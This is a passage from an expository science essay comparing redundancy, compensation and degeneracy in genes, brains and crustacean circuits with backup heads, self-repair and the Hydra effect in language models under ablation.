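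Triple mutants make it possible to measure that overlap. *Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention*, a study in Science, covered 240 pairs of duplicate yeast genes. For each pair, researchers crossed strains that lacked one copy, the other copy or both with an array of other mutants. If the two copies are interchangeable, the third deletion should do unexpected harm, called a negative interaction, only in the strain that lacks both. If the copies have diverged, each will have interactions of its own. The researchers then calculated the fraction of each pair's negative interactions that required both copies to be missing. The pairs fell into two groups. The fraction was low for two thirds of them, which indicates that the copies had diverged, and high for the other third.

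Parts that closely resemble each other don't always back each other up, either. The Scientist's *Duplicated genes may reduce resilience in yeast* describes work by Christian Landry and colleagues on pairs of duplicate genes that depend on each other. Losing one gene makes the other fail, so the pair behaves like an AND gate.

### Two kinds of channel at once

The practical case for combinations is strongest in medicine, where a drug that blocks one part may fail because other parts overlap with it in function. In neuropathic pain, for example, nerve damage can leave nerve cells hyperexcitable, so that they fire repeatedly in response to a stimulus that would normally make them fire once. Sodium flowing through channels in the cell's membrane promotes firing, and potassium flow restrains it. Goaillard and Dufour (2014), in *The pros and cons of degeneracy*, explain experiments by Stéphanie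 Ratté and colleagues, who combined recordings from rat neurons with computer models. Raising the sodium conductance (the ease with which sodium flows), lowering the potassium conductance or doing both can push a neuron over a tipping point into repeated firing. The opposite changes bring it back.

Mice that lack two of the sodium channels involved, Nav1.7 and Nav1.8, still develop neuropathic pain. Goaillard and Dufour suggest that removing the channels may have caused a matching fall in potassium conductance, but this is conjecture. The case does show that a double knockout is ineffective if both deletions shift a balance in the same direction and the cell can restore it by adjusting the other side. Ratté and colleagues found that lowering sodium conductance while raising potassium conductance was the most efficient way to relieve the hyperexcitability, and Goaillard and Dufour argue that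 "dirty" drugs, which act on several channels, might work better than precise ones. The experiments support this for the firing of neurons, which is weaker evidence than a trial in patients.

If each of the two conductance changes moves the neuron halfway to the point where repeated firing stops, neither change will stop the firing alone, but both together will. An experimenter who recorded only whether the firing stopped could mistake these additive effects for a backup mechanism.

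### OR, AND and addition in a language model

The same confusion can arise with attention heads. For the sentence that should end in "Mary", we can measure the output as the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" before it turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the gap is 4 and two heads, A and B, produce all of it. Contributions to the residual stream add up (apart from the rescaling step), so it is natural to expect the loss from ablating both heads to be the sum of the two single losses, whereas a yeast geneticist would multiply. The interaction is again the observed result minus the expected one.

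| Arrangement | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Addition | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating one head at a time would miss both heads in the OR arrangement and make each look indispensable in the AND arrangement. Ablating both heads together gives the same result in all three rows, so it identifies the arrangement only when combined with the single ablations.

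The table uses the gap instead of the model's final choice because counting right answers can make two heads look like a case of synthetic lethality when neither takes over from the other. If A and B each add 2 to the gap and the rest of the model favours "John" by 1, the gap is 3 when the model is intact, 1 with one head ablated and −1 with both ablated. The model therefore still answers "Mary" after either single ablation and switches to "John" only after the double one.

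In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Hang Chen and colleagues use these three arrangements to explain why automatic searches miss parts of a circuit and return different circuits on different runs. One common method removes connections one at a time and discards each one whose removal hardly changes the output. In an OR arrangement, it discards whichever head it tests first. The other head is then necessary, so the search keeps it. Testing the heads in the opposite order would keep the first one instead.

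Their remedy is to combine ablation with the opposite form of activation patching, which restores one component's normal value in a run that otherwise gives a different answer. In the table's terms, restoring A while B stays ablated brings back the full gap of 4 under OR, nothing under AND, and 2 under addition. Parts of an OR arrangement therefore show up when restored but not when ablated, and parts of an AND arrangement show up when ablated but not when restored. Both tests examine one component at a time, so 144 heads require 288 interventions instead of thousands. Geneticists can't run the second test as easily, because it would start from a cell with most of its genes switched off, which would be dead.

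Even together, the two tests can miss heads that matter. Suppose that a model can produce "Mary" either through heads A and B working together or through heads C and D. Ablating any one head leaves the other route intact, and restoring any one head achieves nothing without its partner, so all four look irrelevant in both tests. Their roles show up only when heads are tested in combination, since ablating A and C together breaks both routes and restoring A and B together brings the answer back. Single interventions are therefore most likely to miss the most interesting cases of overlap, in which a model has two routes of several steps each.

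Combined removals could also help explain why GPT-2's accuracy fell to about chance when it lost one of the two subgraphs in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. An experimenter would remove the connections unique to each subgraph separately, and then remove both sets together.

Harle and colleagues' use of a harmless cut as a control would also apply to these experiments. Any ablation can push the residual stream towards values that later layers rarely receive, and two ablations may do so more than one. An experimenter could therefore ablate A and B separately, each time together with a head that has no known part in the task, and compare the results with those of ablating A and B together.

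### The completeness test

Language model researchers were testing combinations by 2022. That year, *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Kevin Wang and colleagues, described a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. With the other heads ablated, the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's score gap between the two names. Because a circuit can score well on this measure of faithfulness while omitting half of an OR arrangement, Wang and colleagues also used other measures.

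They added a completeness test. Let C be the circuit, M the whole model, and F the average score gap. For any set K of heads in the circuit, the experimenter ablates K in the circuit and ablates K in the whole model, and compares the results:

$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

The difference in performance between a complete circuit and the whole model should be small whichever set of components K is ablated from both. Suppose a circuit includes head A but leaves out head B, which can do the same job. The circuit works with A intact. When the experimenter ablates A from both, the circuit fails but the whole model still works because it has B, and the difference shows that the circuit is missing a component.

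A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Wang and colleagues used random sets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and a greedy search that builds a set step by step to maximize the difference between the circuit and the model. Their circuit did well on random sets, but the greedy search found sets for which it behaved quite differently from the model. Random sets are a weak test for deep backups. If the circuit includes three interchangeable heads and omits a fourth, the difference appears only when K contains all three. If K includes each head with probability one half, the chance of this is one in eight, and with eight interchangeable heads in the circuit it falls to one in 256.

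They used the same idea in reverse to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit. A head qualifies if removing it matters once some set of other heads has been removed. This criterion admits heads that single ablations would miss, including heads that take over when others fail.

### Choosing which combinations to test

GPT-2 Small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, far fewer than the 36 billion gene triples in yeast. With 100 sentences for each combination, testing all the pairs would take about a million runs, which is easy, and testing all the triples would take about 49 million, which is feasible. But heads are coarse units. The model's MLPs also have 36,864 neurons, which make about 679 million pairs, and larger models have far more heads and neurons. An experimenter would also have to repeat the work for each task, whereas the yeast map uses one measure, growth, for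 every gene.

Geneticists facing this problem test a sample and use it to predict the rest. Kuzmin and colleagues chose their 1,182 array strains because the strains' interactions represented the rest of the genome well. They also found that pairwise data help to identify promising triples. The best of three predictors was the similarity of two genes' profiles, which had a correlation of 0.41 with the number of three-way interactions and so left most of the variation unexplained. An experimenter could build the same kind of profile for heads by ablating all pairs in a small model, then check whether the profiles predict which triples matter. Ablating every triple is also feasible in GPT-2 Small, so the check could be complete, which is not yet possible in yeast.

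In human cells, researchers most often narrow the search by testing pairs of genes that share ancestry, called paralogs. *Expanding cancer therapy options through genome-scale identification of synthetic lethal paralogs*, a dissertation on lung cancer, compares a rate of synthetic lethality below 3 per cent among unrelated human pairs with 25 per cent among duplicated yeast genes. The figures come from different species, so the true advantage of paralogs in human cells may be smaller. Attention heads have no shared ancestry, because they start training from separate random weights. A researcher could look instead for heads that attend to the same words or write similar values into the residual stream, but would first have to show that such heads back each other up more often than others do. Even then, the yeast dispute suggests that similar heads would account for only part of the buffering.

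Harle and colleagues found another 95 candidate pairs with a method that seems easier to apply to language models. They looked for genes that are more often essential in cell lines where a second gene is naturally inactive or nearly so. The equivalent would be to collect sentences on which head B contributes little and check whether ablating head A does more damage on those sentences than on others. This requires only single ablations and ordinary recordings, although the two sets of sentences may differ in other ways that explain the result.

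Simulations can remove more genes at once than any of these laboratory methods. Meilijson, Kupiec and Ruppin (2006), in *Multiple knockout analysis of genetic robustness in the yeast metabolic network*, removed many genes at once from a computer model of yeast metabolism and found sets of up to eight genes that back one another up. Their results depend on the accuracy of the metabolic model, whereas an ablation in a language model acts on the actual system. But if attention heads backed one another up in sets of eight, there would be about 3.8 trillion possible sets to test in GPT-2 Small alone, so an experimenter would still need a way to choose among them.

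## How a system compensates after a part is removed

The results of single and double removals are easiest to interpret when the remaining parts work as they did before, but in living things those parts often change. A cell that loses a gene may make more of a related protein, and a brain that loses one region may come to rely on another, so the experimenter measures a system that has already adjusted to the loss.

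*Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) dates the first report of compensation after a gene knockout to work on yeast in 1969. Compensation became easier to detect once researchers could remove the same part in several ways and compare the results.

### Mutants and knockdowns in zebrafish

Unlike a knockout, a knockdown leaves the gene intact and reduces the amount of protein that cells make from it, usually for a limited time. In zebrafish the usual tool is a morpholino, a short synthetic strand that sticks to a gene's messenger RNA (the working copy from which cells make the protein) and blocks protein production. By 2015 geneticists had found many genes for which a morpholino caused severe defects and a knockout caused none. Many geneticists suspected that the defects came from the morpholinos being toxic.

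Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, tested this suspicion on egfl7, a gene active in the cells that line blood vessels. Embryos that received the morpholino had badly formed vessels. Mutants missing four DNA letters, a deletion that cuts the protein short, looked normal and grew into fertile adults, though a few, under 5 per cent, had small brain haemorrhages.

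If the morpholino caused vessel defects through toxicity, it should harm mutants as much as normal embryos. The team bred parents that each carried one mutant copy of the gene, injected the offspring, and selected 32 embryos with vessel defects. If the morpholino had harmed all the offspring equally, about 8 of the 32 would have had two normal copies, 16 one mutant copy and 8 two mutant copies. The actual numbers were 17, 12 and 3. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 affected embryos had two mutant copies. The morpholino therefore harmed embryos mainly by removing the Egfl7 protein, which the mutants already lacked.

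The mutants had to be coping in some other way. Among more than 6,000 proteins, the team found one, Emilin3a, whose level differed significantly between mutant and normal embryos. The mutants had over five times as much of it, while embryos with the morpholino had no significant increase. Emilins share a functional region with Egfl7, and injecting messenger RNA for Emilin2 or Emilin3 along with the morpholino prevented circulation defects in many embryos. Rossi and colleagues also blocked the Egfl7 gene with CRISPR interference, which stops cells from copying a gene into RNA without changing the DNA. This cut the gene's messenger RNA by about 60 per cent and, like the morpholino, caused vessel defects without increasing emilin expression.

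Rossi and colleagues concluded from this that a morpholino dose should cause no extra defects in an animal that already lacks the gene, and should not activate p53, a gene that often responds to off-target damage. In their embryos, 1 nanogram did not activate p53, but 2 and 4 nanograms did. Balciunas (2018), in *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?*, adds that it may be prudent to confirm a mutant's defect with a second, independently made mutation.

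### Damaged messages as the trigger

El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, studied six zebrafish mutants and four lines of mouse cells in which a mutation had increased the activity of a related gene. They traced the increase to the breakdown of the mutated gene's messenger RNA, not to a feedback loop in which the cell detects that a protein is missing and makes more of a substitute. When they gave four of the fish mutants normal messenger RNA for the missing protein, the related genes stayed just as active, so lack of the protein was not the cause.

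The researchers suspected that the faulty messenger RNA triggered the response. Cells have a quality-control system that destroys messenger RNA with a stop signal in the wrong place, and the related genes became more active only in mutants that were destroying the faulty RNA. Disabling the quality-control gene upf1 abolished the response in three fish mutants. Normal embryos, which lacked no protein, also showed the response when injected with a form of RNA that cells quickly destroy. The response depended on sequence similarity. In the mouse cells, at least half of the genes that resembled the mutated one became more active, compared with at most 21 per cent of the others. Geneticists call this process transcriptional adaptation.

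The team then deleted the whole gene, or the stretch of DNA where its copying starts, so that the cell made no messenger RNA to destroy. In most cases tested, these mutants did not adapt, and their defects were worse. Fish without the egfl7 gene had pronounced vessel defects and a smaller rise in emilin gene activity. A four-letter deletion did less visible harm than removing the whole gene because it also triggered compensation.

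*Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* identifies a protein, ILF3, that connects the destruction of messenger RNA in the cytoplasm to gene activity in the nucleus. Researchers have since found transcriptional adaptation in worms, silkworms, mice and human cells, though *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* describes the exact trigger as still under debate. In *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, worms with a faulty act-5 gene switched on a replacement, act-3, in the intestine, although act-3 mainly works in other tissues.

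But *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* reports finding no such compensation in wild yeast. In human nerve cell precursors, *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found compensation early in development but not at a later stage. A geneticist therefore cannot assume that a mutant with no apparent defect is compensating for its lost gene, and has to look for compensation in the right tissue at the right time.

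### Silenced brains and damaged brains

In neuroscience the mismatch is often reversed, with a brief intervention causing more harm than a permanent one. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues reported that briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats severely disrupted a learned movement pattern, and that briefly silencing a region called Nif in songbirds severely disrupted their learned courtship song. Both skills recovered without retraining after permanent lesions of the same areas.

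In songbirds, Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song. Suddenly silencing Nif disrupted HVC's activity and the song, but after a permanent lesion, both recovered within days. The sudden silencing therefore made Nif look necessary for the song itself, when the birds mainly needed HVC to work properly.

Such side effects are probably common. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* found that silencing one spot in the cortex had mixed effects on activity in the surrounding network. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers used light to silence hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. As a side effect, other cells that had been quiet immediately became active and formed an alternative map of the place. The animals later lost their preference for the place.

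Permanent lesions can also be misleading. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in songbirds' HVC. The birds' song was severely degraded for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to its original form, but two features of HVC's activity stayed abnormal. The recovery does not show that the muted neurons had been unimportant, because the brain worked differently after the lesion.

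Eye movements show both problems. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, permanent damage to either region impairs rapid eye movements only for a while, but damage to both causes a lasting impairment. The two regions look like a synthetic lethal pair, but the review cites them as a case where temporary and permanent lesions have produced different results.

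As a precaution, researchers usually vary the speed of removal and record from the connected areas during it. A sudden deficit that fades within days, as downstream activity returns to normal, suggests an indirect effect, whereas a slow recovery that leaves activity permanently altered suggests that the brain has reorganised.

### Mitchell's argument

In *Exporting Causal Knowledge in Evolutionary and Developmental Biology* (2008), the philosopher of science Sandra Mitchell used knockout experiments to question James Woodward's interventionism, a standard account of causation. She presented degeneracy in gene networks as a difficulty for this account. On Woodward's view, X causes Y if Y would change under some intervention on X that affects Y only through X. Woodward also discusses modularity, the condition that one causal relationship in a system can change while the others stay the same.

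A gene network that reorganises after a knockout seems to violate modularity. Suppose gene A normally does a job and gene B takes over when A is gone. Removing A also changes what B does, so comparing the mutant with a normal animal doesn't isolate A's contribution. If B takes over completely, the comparison shows no effect, and a careless interventionist would conclude that A never caused anything. Mitchell argues that independence between parts must be established for each system, and that degenerate networks may lack it.

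Because of transcriptional adaptation, an interventionist can defend the theory here by replying that the knockout was a bad intervention. The egfl7 mutation removed a protein, but the decaying mRNA also raised expression of the emilin genes. The mutation therefore had a second effect on the vessels that did not run through Egfl7, which breaks the rule for interventions. The morpholino and the full deletion come closer to meeting that rule, and both revealed the gene's role.

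The songbird cases need a different reply, because in them the loss of input itself seems to trigger the recovery. An interventionist can add a causal arrow from the lost part to the compensating part, then ask what effect the lost part has when the compensating part is held fixed. If the compensating part responds to its inputs by the same rule as before, modularity still holds. But a neuron that has strengthened or weakened its connections no longer follows the same rule. The interventionist then needs a larger causal model that includes the connections as variables, and biologists rarely know enough to build one. In these cases, Mitchell's argument is still mostly persuasive as a warning about the limits of what a lesion can show.

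This difficulty mostly disappears within a single run of a language model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a transformer as a causal model of Woodward's general kind, in which every component is a function with known weights. Ablating one component replaces its function with a fixed value and leaves all the other functions unchanged. Later components may receive different inputs and so give different outputs, but their weights are frozen. Modularity therefore holds by construction, and an experimenter can reset any later component to its normal value to measure what its response contributed. Even under these conditions, ablation provoked compensation.

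### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and called them name movers. When they ablated all three, the score gap between the names fell by only 5 per cent because eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated.

Before the ablation, four of the eight heads that compensated behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one mostly copied the wrong name, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Heads that normally do different things but produce the same answer after a loss fit the biological definition of degeneracy better than that of redundancy.

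McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a baseball player played. When they ablated one attention layer at a time, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the right answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the score of the leading answer, but they lowered it less when that answer had less support. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, the random disabling of parts during training that Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause of backup heads.

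Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from prepared prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. Their measure compares two changes after an ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

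"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair across several families of models, mostly in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven. A model could compensate well for the loss of an attention head on one token and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on another, and sometimes the score rose above its original value. The paper concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely and identified two partial ones.

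A small number of neurons provided part of the repair. They had been working against the head's contribution and did so less once the head was ablated, as the late layers did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, the most helpful neuron compensated for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. The helpful neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

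### Repair by rescaling

The other mechanism was rescaling, a step in which nothing takes over the lost work. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Heads that support the same answer tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, with S and S′ as the divisors before and after ablation, the change in the right token's score is

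$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a token has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 after that head is removed. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. Rescaling has offset more than half of the expected loss, although no other head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling may account for 30 per cent of self-repair.

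This is the closest parallel in a model to a toxic morpholino, because the effect comes from the method of removal. The kind of ablation determines how far the stream moves from its usual values. For one head, setting the output to zero raised the ratio above 1 on every token examined, while substituting the head's output from another text did so on about 91 per cent of them. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its normal value.

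The backup name movers pass that test. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked every head in GPT-2 Small by how much its ablation effect grew after the three name movers were removed. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the divisor was held at its normal value, the known backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth and the score rose to 0.983, so rescaling had added noise to the result but had not created it.

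As a control, like the harmless cut in the cancer cell experiments, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall disturbance to the output. Ablating the 16 best matches gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. So the backups responded to the loss of the name movers in particular, and an equally large disturbance elsewhere did not reveal them.

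### Standing opposition or recruitment

The backup heads were already active before ablation, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Together the eight heads added 0.57 to the gap between the two names' scores before ablation and 1.68 after it, and the gap fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the team ablated the name movers but fixed the backups at their normal output, the gap shrank by a further 0.57, which confirms that their increased contribution did part of the repair. The backups also contributed more as the team removed one, two and then three name movers.

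These results fit two descriptions. The backups may have been inactive in some respect until the loss switched them on, or they may always respond in proportion to what the name movers write. Ablation alone can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares only two conditions, with the name movers present and with them removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured the points in between. They gave four models pairs of statements that differed in one fact, so that one was true and the other false, and asked for a verdict. In each model one or two neurons carried over half of the total effect on the verdict. The team called these the core and adjusted them in steps. If a core neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a′ − a, then setting the neuron to any value v corresponds to a dose

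$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 is the neutral midpoint, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. A backup that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the dose fell below some threshold. The components downstream instead followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here E is a component's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part of E that does not depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of them γ was negative, so they opposed the core, and weakening the core weakened their opposition. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. They fitted the lines to three doses and then predicted doses in between, with a median error of 9 per cent of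 each component's range.

On this account, the mechanism for self-repair was already present before the ablation. Suppose a head contributes 1 on its own and has a γ of −0.4. It adds 0.6 in the intact model, 1 when the core is neutral and 1.4 when the core is reversed. An experimenter who saw only the rise from 0.6 to 1 would conclude that the head had changed its behavior to compensate, although it followed the same rule throughout.

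The equation also shows a problem with zero ablation. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero puts it far outside its usual range in both cases. For the true statement, the dose is −4, a reversal four times stronger than swapping in the false statement's value. For the false statement, the dose is +4, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal when the experimenter meant to remove it.

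Ahmad and colleagues offer this as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda doubted existed. Their evidence is good for the task they tested, a true-or-false verdict read from one token. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response on that task, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated, which suggests that the mix of mechanisms varies with the task and the measure. On the sentences about John and Mary, seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that their method could reach followed the line, all as counterweights. The other three did not, so another kind of recruitment remains possible. Gong and colleagues' method also agreed only weakly with measured repair outside the known backups, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 over twelve test cases.

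In zebrafish cells, broken messenger RNA triggers the compensating response, but a language model has no signal that indicates damage. A later attention head receives only the residual stream, which lacks whatever an ablated earlier head would have written. Rushing and Nanda describe how this absence could trigger compensation. An early component might write a signal that a name needs copying, and the first head to copy the name might also write a signal that the copying is done. If that head is ablated, the stream still indicates that the name needs copying, so a later head that can copy names does so.

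Rushing and Nanda present this idea as speculative, and their evidence for it is suggestive. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names. Adding some heads' own output to their input also made those heads do less. But heads that handle basic copying patterns did not seem to have backups.

### Recovery through further training

A language model with frozen weights cannot compensate in the slow ways that biological systems do, such as by changing gene activity or forming new connections between neurons. The counterpart in a language model is further training after the damage. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez removed the neurons most closely tied to particular concepts, retrained the models, and reported that performance returned quickly. The concepts reappeared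 partly in earlier layers and partly in neurons that already responded to related meanings. This is closer to the songbirds' recovery than the Hydra effect is, because retraining changes the model's weights.

*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (November 2026) also bears on compensation, though it studies damaged weights rather than ablated heads. A language model chose corrections to the damaged weights of smaller models, and researchers then trained a small set of added weights on 32 examples. Accuracy reached about 86 per cent after 25 training steps and 94 per cent after 500. Because the procedure combines direct correction with training, the final accuracy doesn't show how much the smaller models relearned.

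*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) compared repaired weights with the originals. A model with 27 billion parameters repaired a damaged copy of itself by editing its weights, which three models of other sizes failed to do. None of the 139,264 weights in the damaged rows returned to its original value. The repaired rows were no more similar to the originals than random numbers are, but their overall size fell from 825 to about 40, much closer to the original 3.85. The repair seems to have worked largely by shrinking the damaged values until they did little harm.

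Restored performance is weak evidence that the old mechanism is back. A researcher could measure accuracy immediately after ablating a head, train the model with the head still ablated, and measure again. If accuracy falls at first and then recovers, the model had been using the head and other parts have since learned to do what it did. The researcher could then put the original head back into the retrained model and test whether it still improves accuracy, which geneticists usually cannot do with a deleted gene in a grown mouse.

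## Describing many working solutions instead of an average one

Animals of the same species can behave alike while their nervous systems work differently, whether they are healthy or have compensated for a loss. A researcher who averages measurements from several animals may therefore describe a nervous system that none of them has. Neuroscientists learned this largely from a small circuit in crabs and lobsters, and many now describe a set of working solutions instead of a single typical one.

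### The pyloric circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Its pyloric circuit produces a three-phase rhythm. One anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons act as the pacemaker and fire a burst of spikes together. The single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires next, followed by the five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. In lobsters the cycle repeats about every 1.5 seconds.

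All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory. The pacemaker silences the LP and PY neurons, which rebound and fire once the inhibition wears off. The LP neuron receives mainly fast inhibition and the PY neurons mainly slow inhibition, so the LP neuron recovers first. The circuit is convenient to study because researchers know its neurons and connections and can see from a recording whether the rhythm is normal.

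Neuroscientists often assumed that such a circuit works only if the animal sets its synapses and ion channels to particular values. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons (a combined AB and PD pacemaker, an LP and a PY) joined by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP neuron and six of the PY neuron, each with its own mix of ion channels. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁶ × 6⁴).

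| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features of the rhythm within the range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 features within 10% of one chosen circuit | 207 to 633 | about 0.001% to 0.003% |

The last row covers three searches, around a fast, a medium and a slow circuit. The stricter requirements greatly reduced the number of circuits but hardly narrowed the range of neurons and synapse strengths in them. All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce a rhythm within the lobster range, and six of the seven synapses still covered their full range of strengths. The exception, the synapse from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of these circuits and never stronger than 30. It is also weak in real animals. The speed of the rhythm depended mostly on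 which pacemaker the circuit had.

Measurements in real animals are consistent with the simulation. Marder (2023) reports in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* that any given parameter varies two- to sixfold between animals. The simulation is simpler than the animal, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work under the chemicals that modulate the rhythm in living animals.

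### The average neuron that fired three times

The average of many working settings can behave differently from all of them. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed this in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. They had measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron in 22 crab preparations and found that each varied three- to fourfold. To imitate this variation, they built 2,000 model neurons with five conductances drawn at random. Of these, 164 fired a single spike per burst, but a model built from the average conductances of those 164 fired three.

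Two of the five conductances explain most of this. Sodium flowing in produces a spike, and a potassium current called the delayed rectifier resets the neuron so it can fire again.

| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Delayed-rectifier potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
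| Average of the 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

Both conductances must be high for a neuron to fire a second spike, so it fires only one if either is low. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm along each axis. Their average lies between the arms, where both conductances are high enough for more spikes. Of 500 models drawn from within one standard deviation of the average, only 28 per cent fired one spike per burst.

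Plotting either conductance alone shows a single cluster of mostly low values, not two groups. The L appears only when both conductances are measured in the same neuron, so an experimenter who measured sodium in some neurons and potassium in others would miss it. Averaging did work for neurons that fire two or more spikes per burst, because their average falls inside the region they occupy.

Marder warns of a related error in brain imaging. If some people use one brain area for a task and others use a different one, the average image shows both areas active, as though everyone used both.

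### Building, filtering and reading a population

To avoid describing an average solution, researchers build a population of models that have different internal parameters but all reproduce the observed behaviour. They generate candidate models, keep those that match recordings, and study what the remaining models have in common.

Prinz and colleagues could test every combination because their circuit had only ten adjustable choices. In a circuit with 34 conductances, trying just three values for each would require about 17 quadrillion combinations. For circuits that large, researchers draw values at random or use a search that improves on its earlier guesses. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a way to estimate the whole distribution of values that fit the data for 31 parameters of the pyloric circuit. Researchers can then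 check whether the working solutions form one connected region, in which an animal could drift from one solution to another without losing the rhythm.

Researchers judge which parameters are free by how widely each one varies among the working solutions. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, which uses a simplified pyloric circuit, seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range, although the rhythms were similar. However, a parameter can vary widely and still depend on another. Sodium conductance varied widely among the one-spike neurons, but neurons with high sodium conductance needed low potassium conductance.

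Researchers therefore also look for parameters that vary together. In *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms* (2024), Fyon, Franci and colleagues sampled 200 models of a bursting crab neuron and 200 of a dopamine neuron that fires slow single spikes. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the models differ most. The main direction accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in both types, and three or four directions together accounted for more than 80 per cent.

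They traced the variation to two sources. One is scaling, in which all of a neuron's conductances are larger or smaller by the same factor. This preserves the firing pattern but changes how strongly the neuron responds to input. The main direction of variation was close to pure scaling, with an alignment of 0.8 in the crab neuron and 0.9 in the dopamine neuron, where 1 is perfect alignment. The other is a change in the ratios between conductances that also preserves the pattern, as when a neuron has less of one channel and more of another with a similar function.

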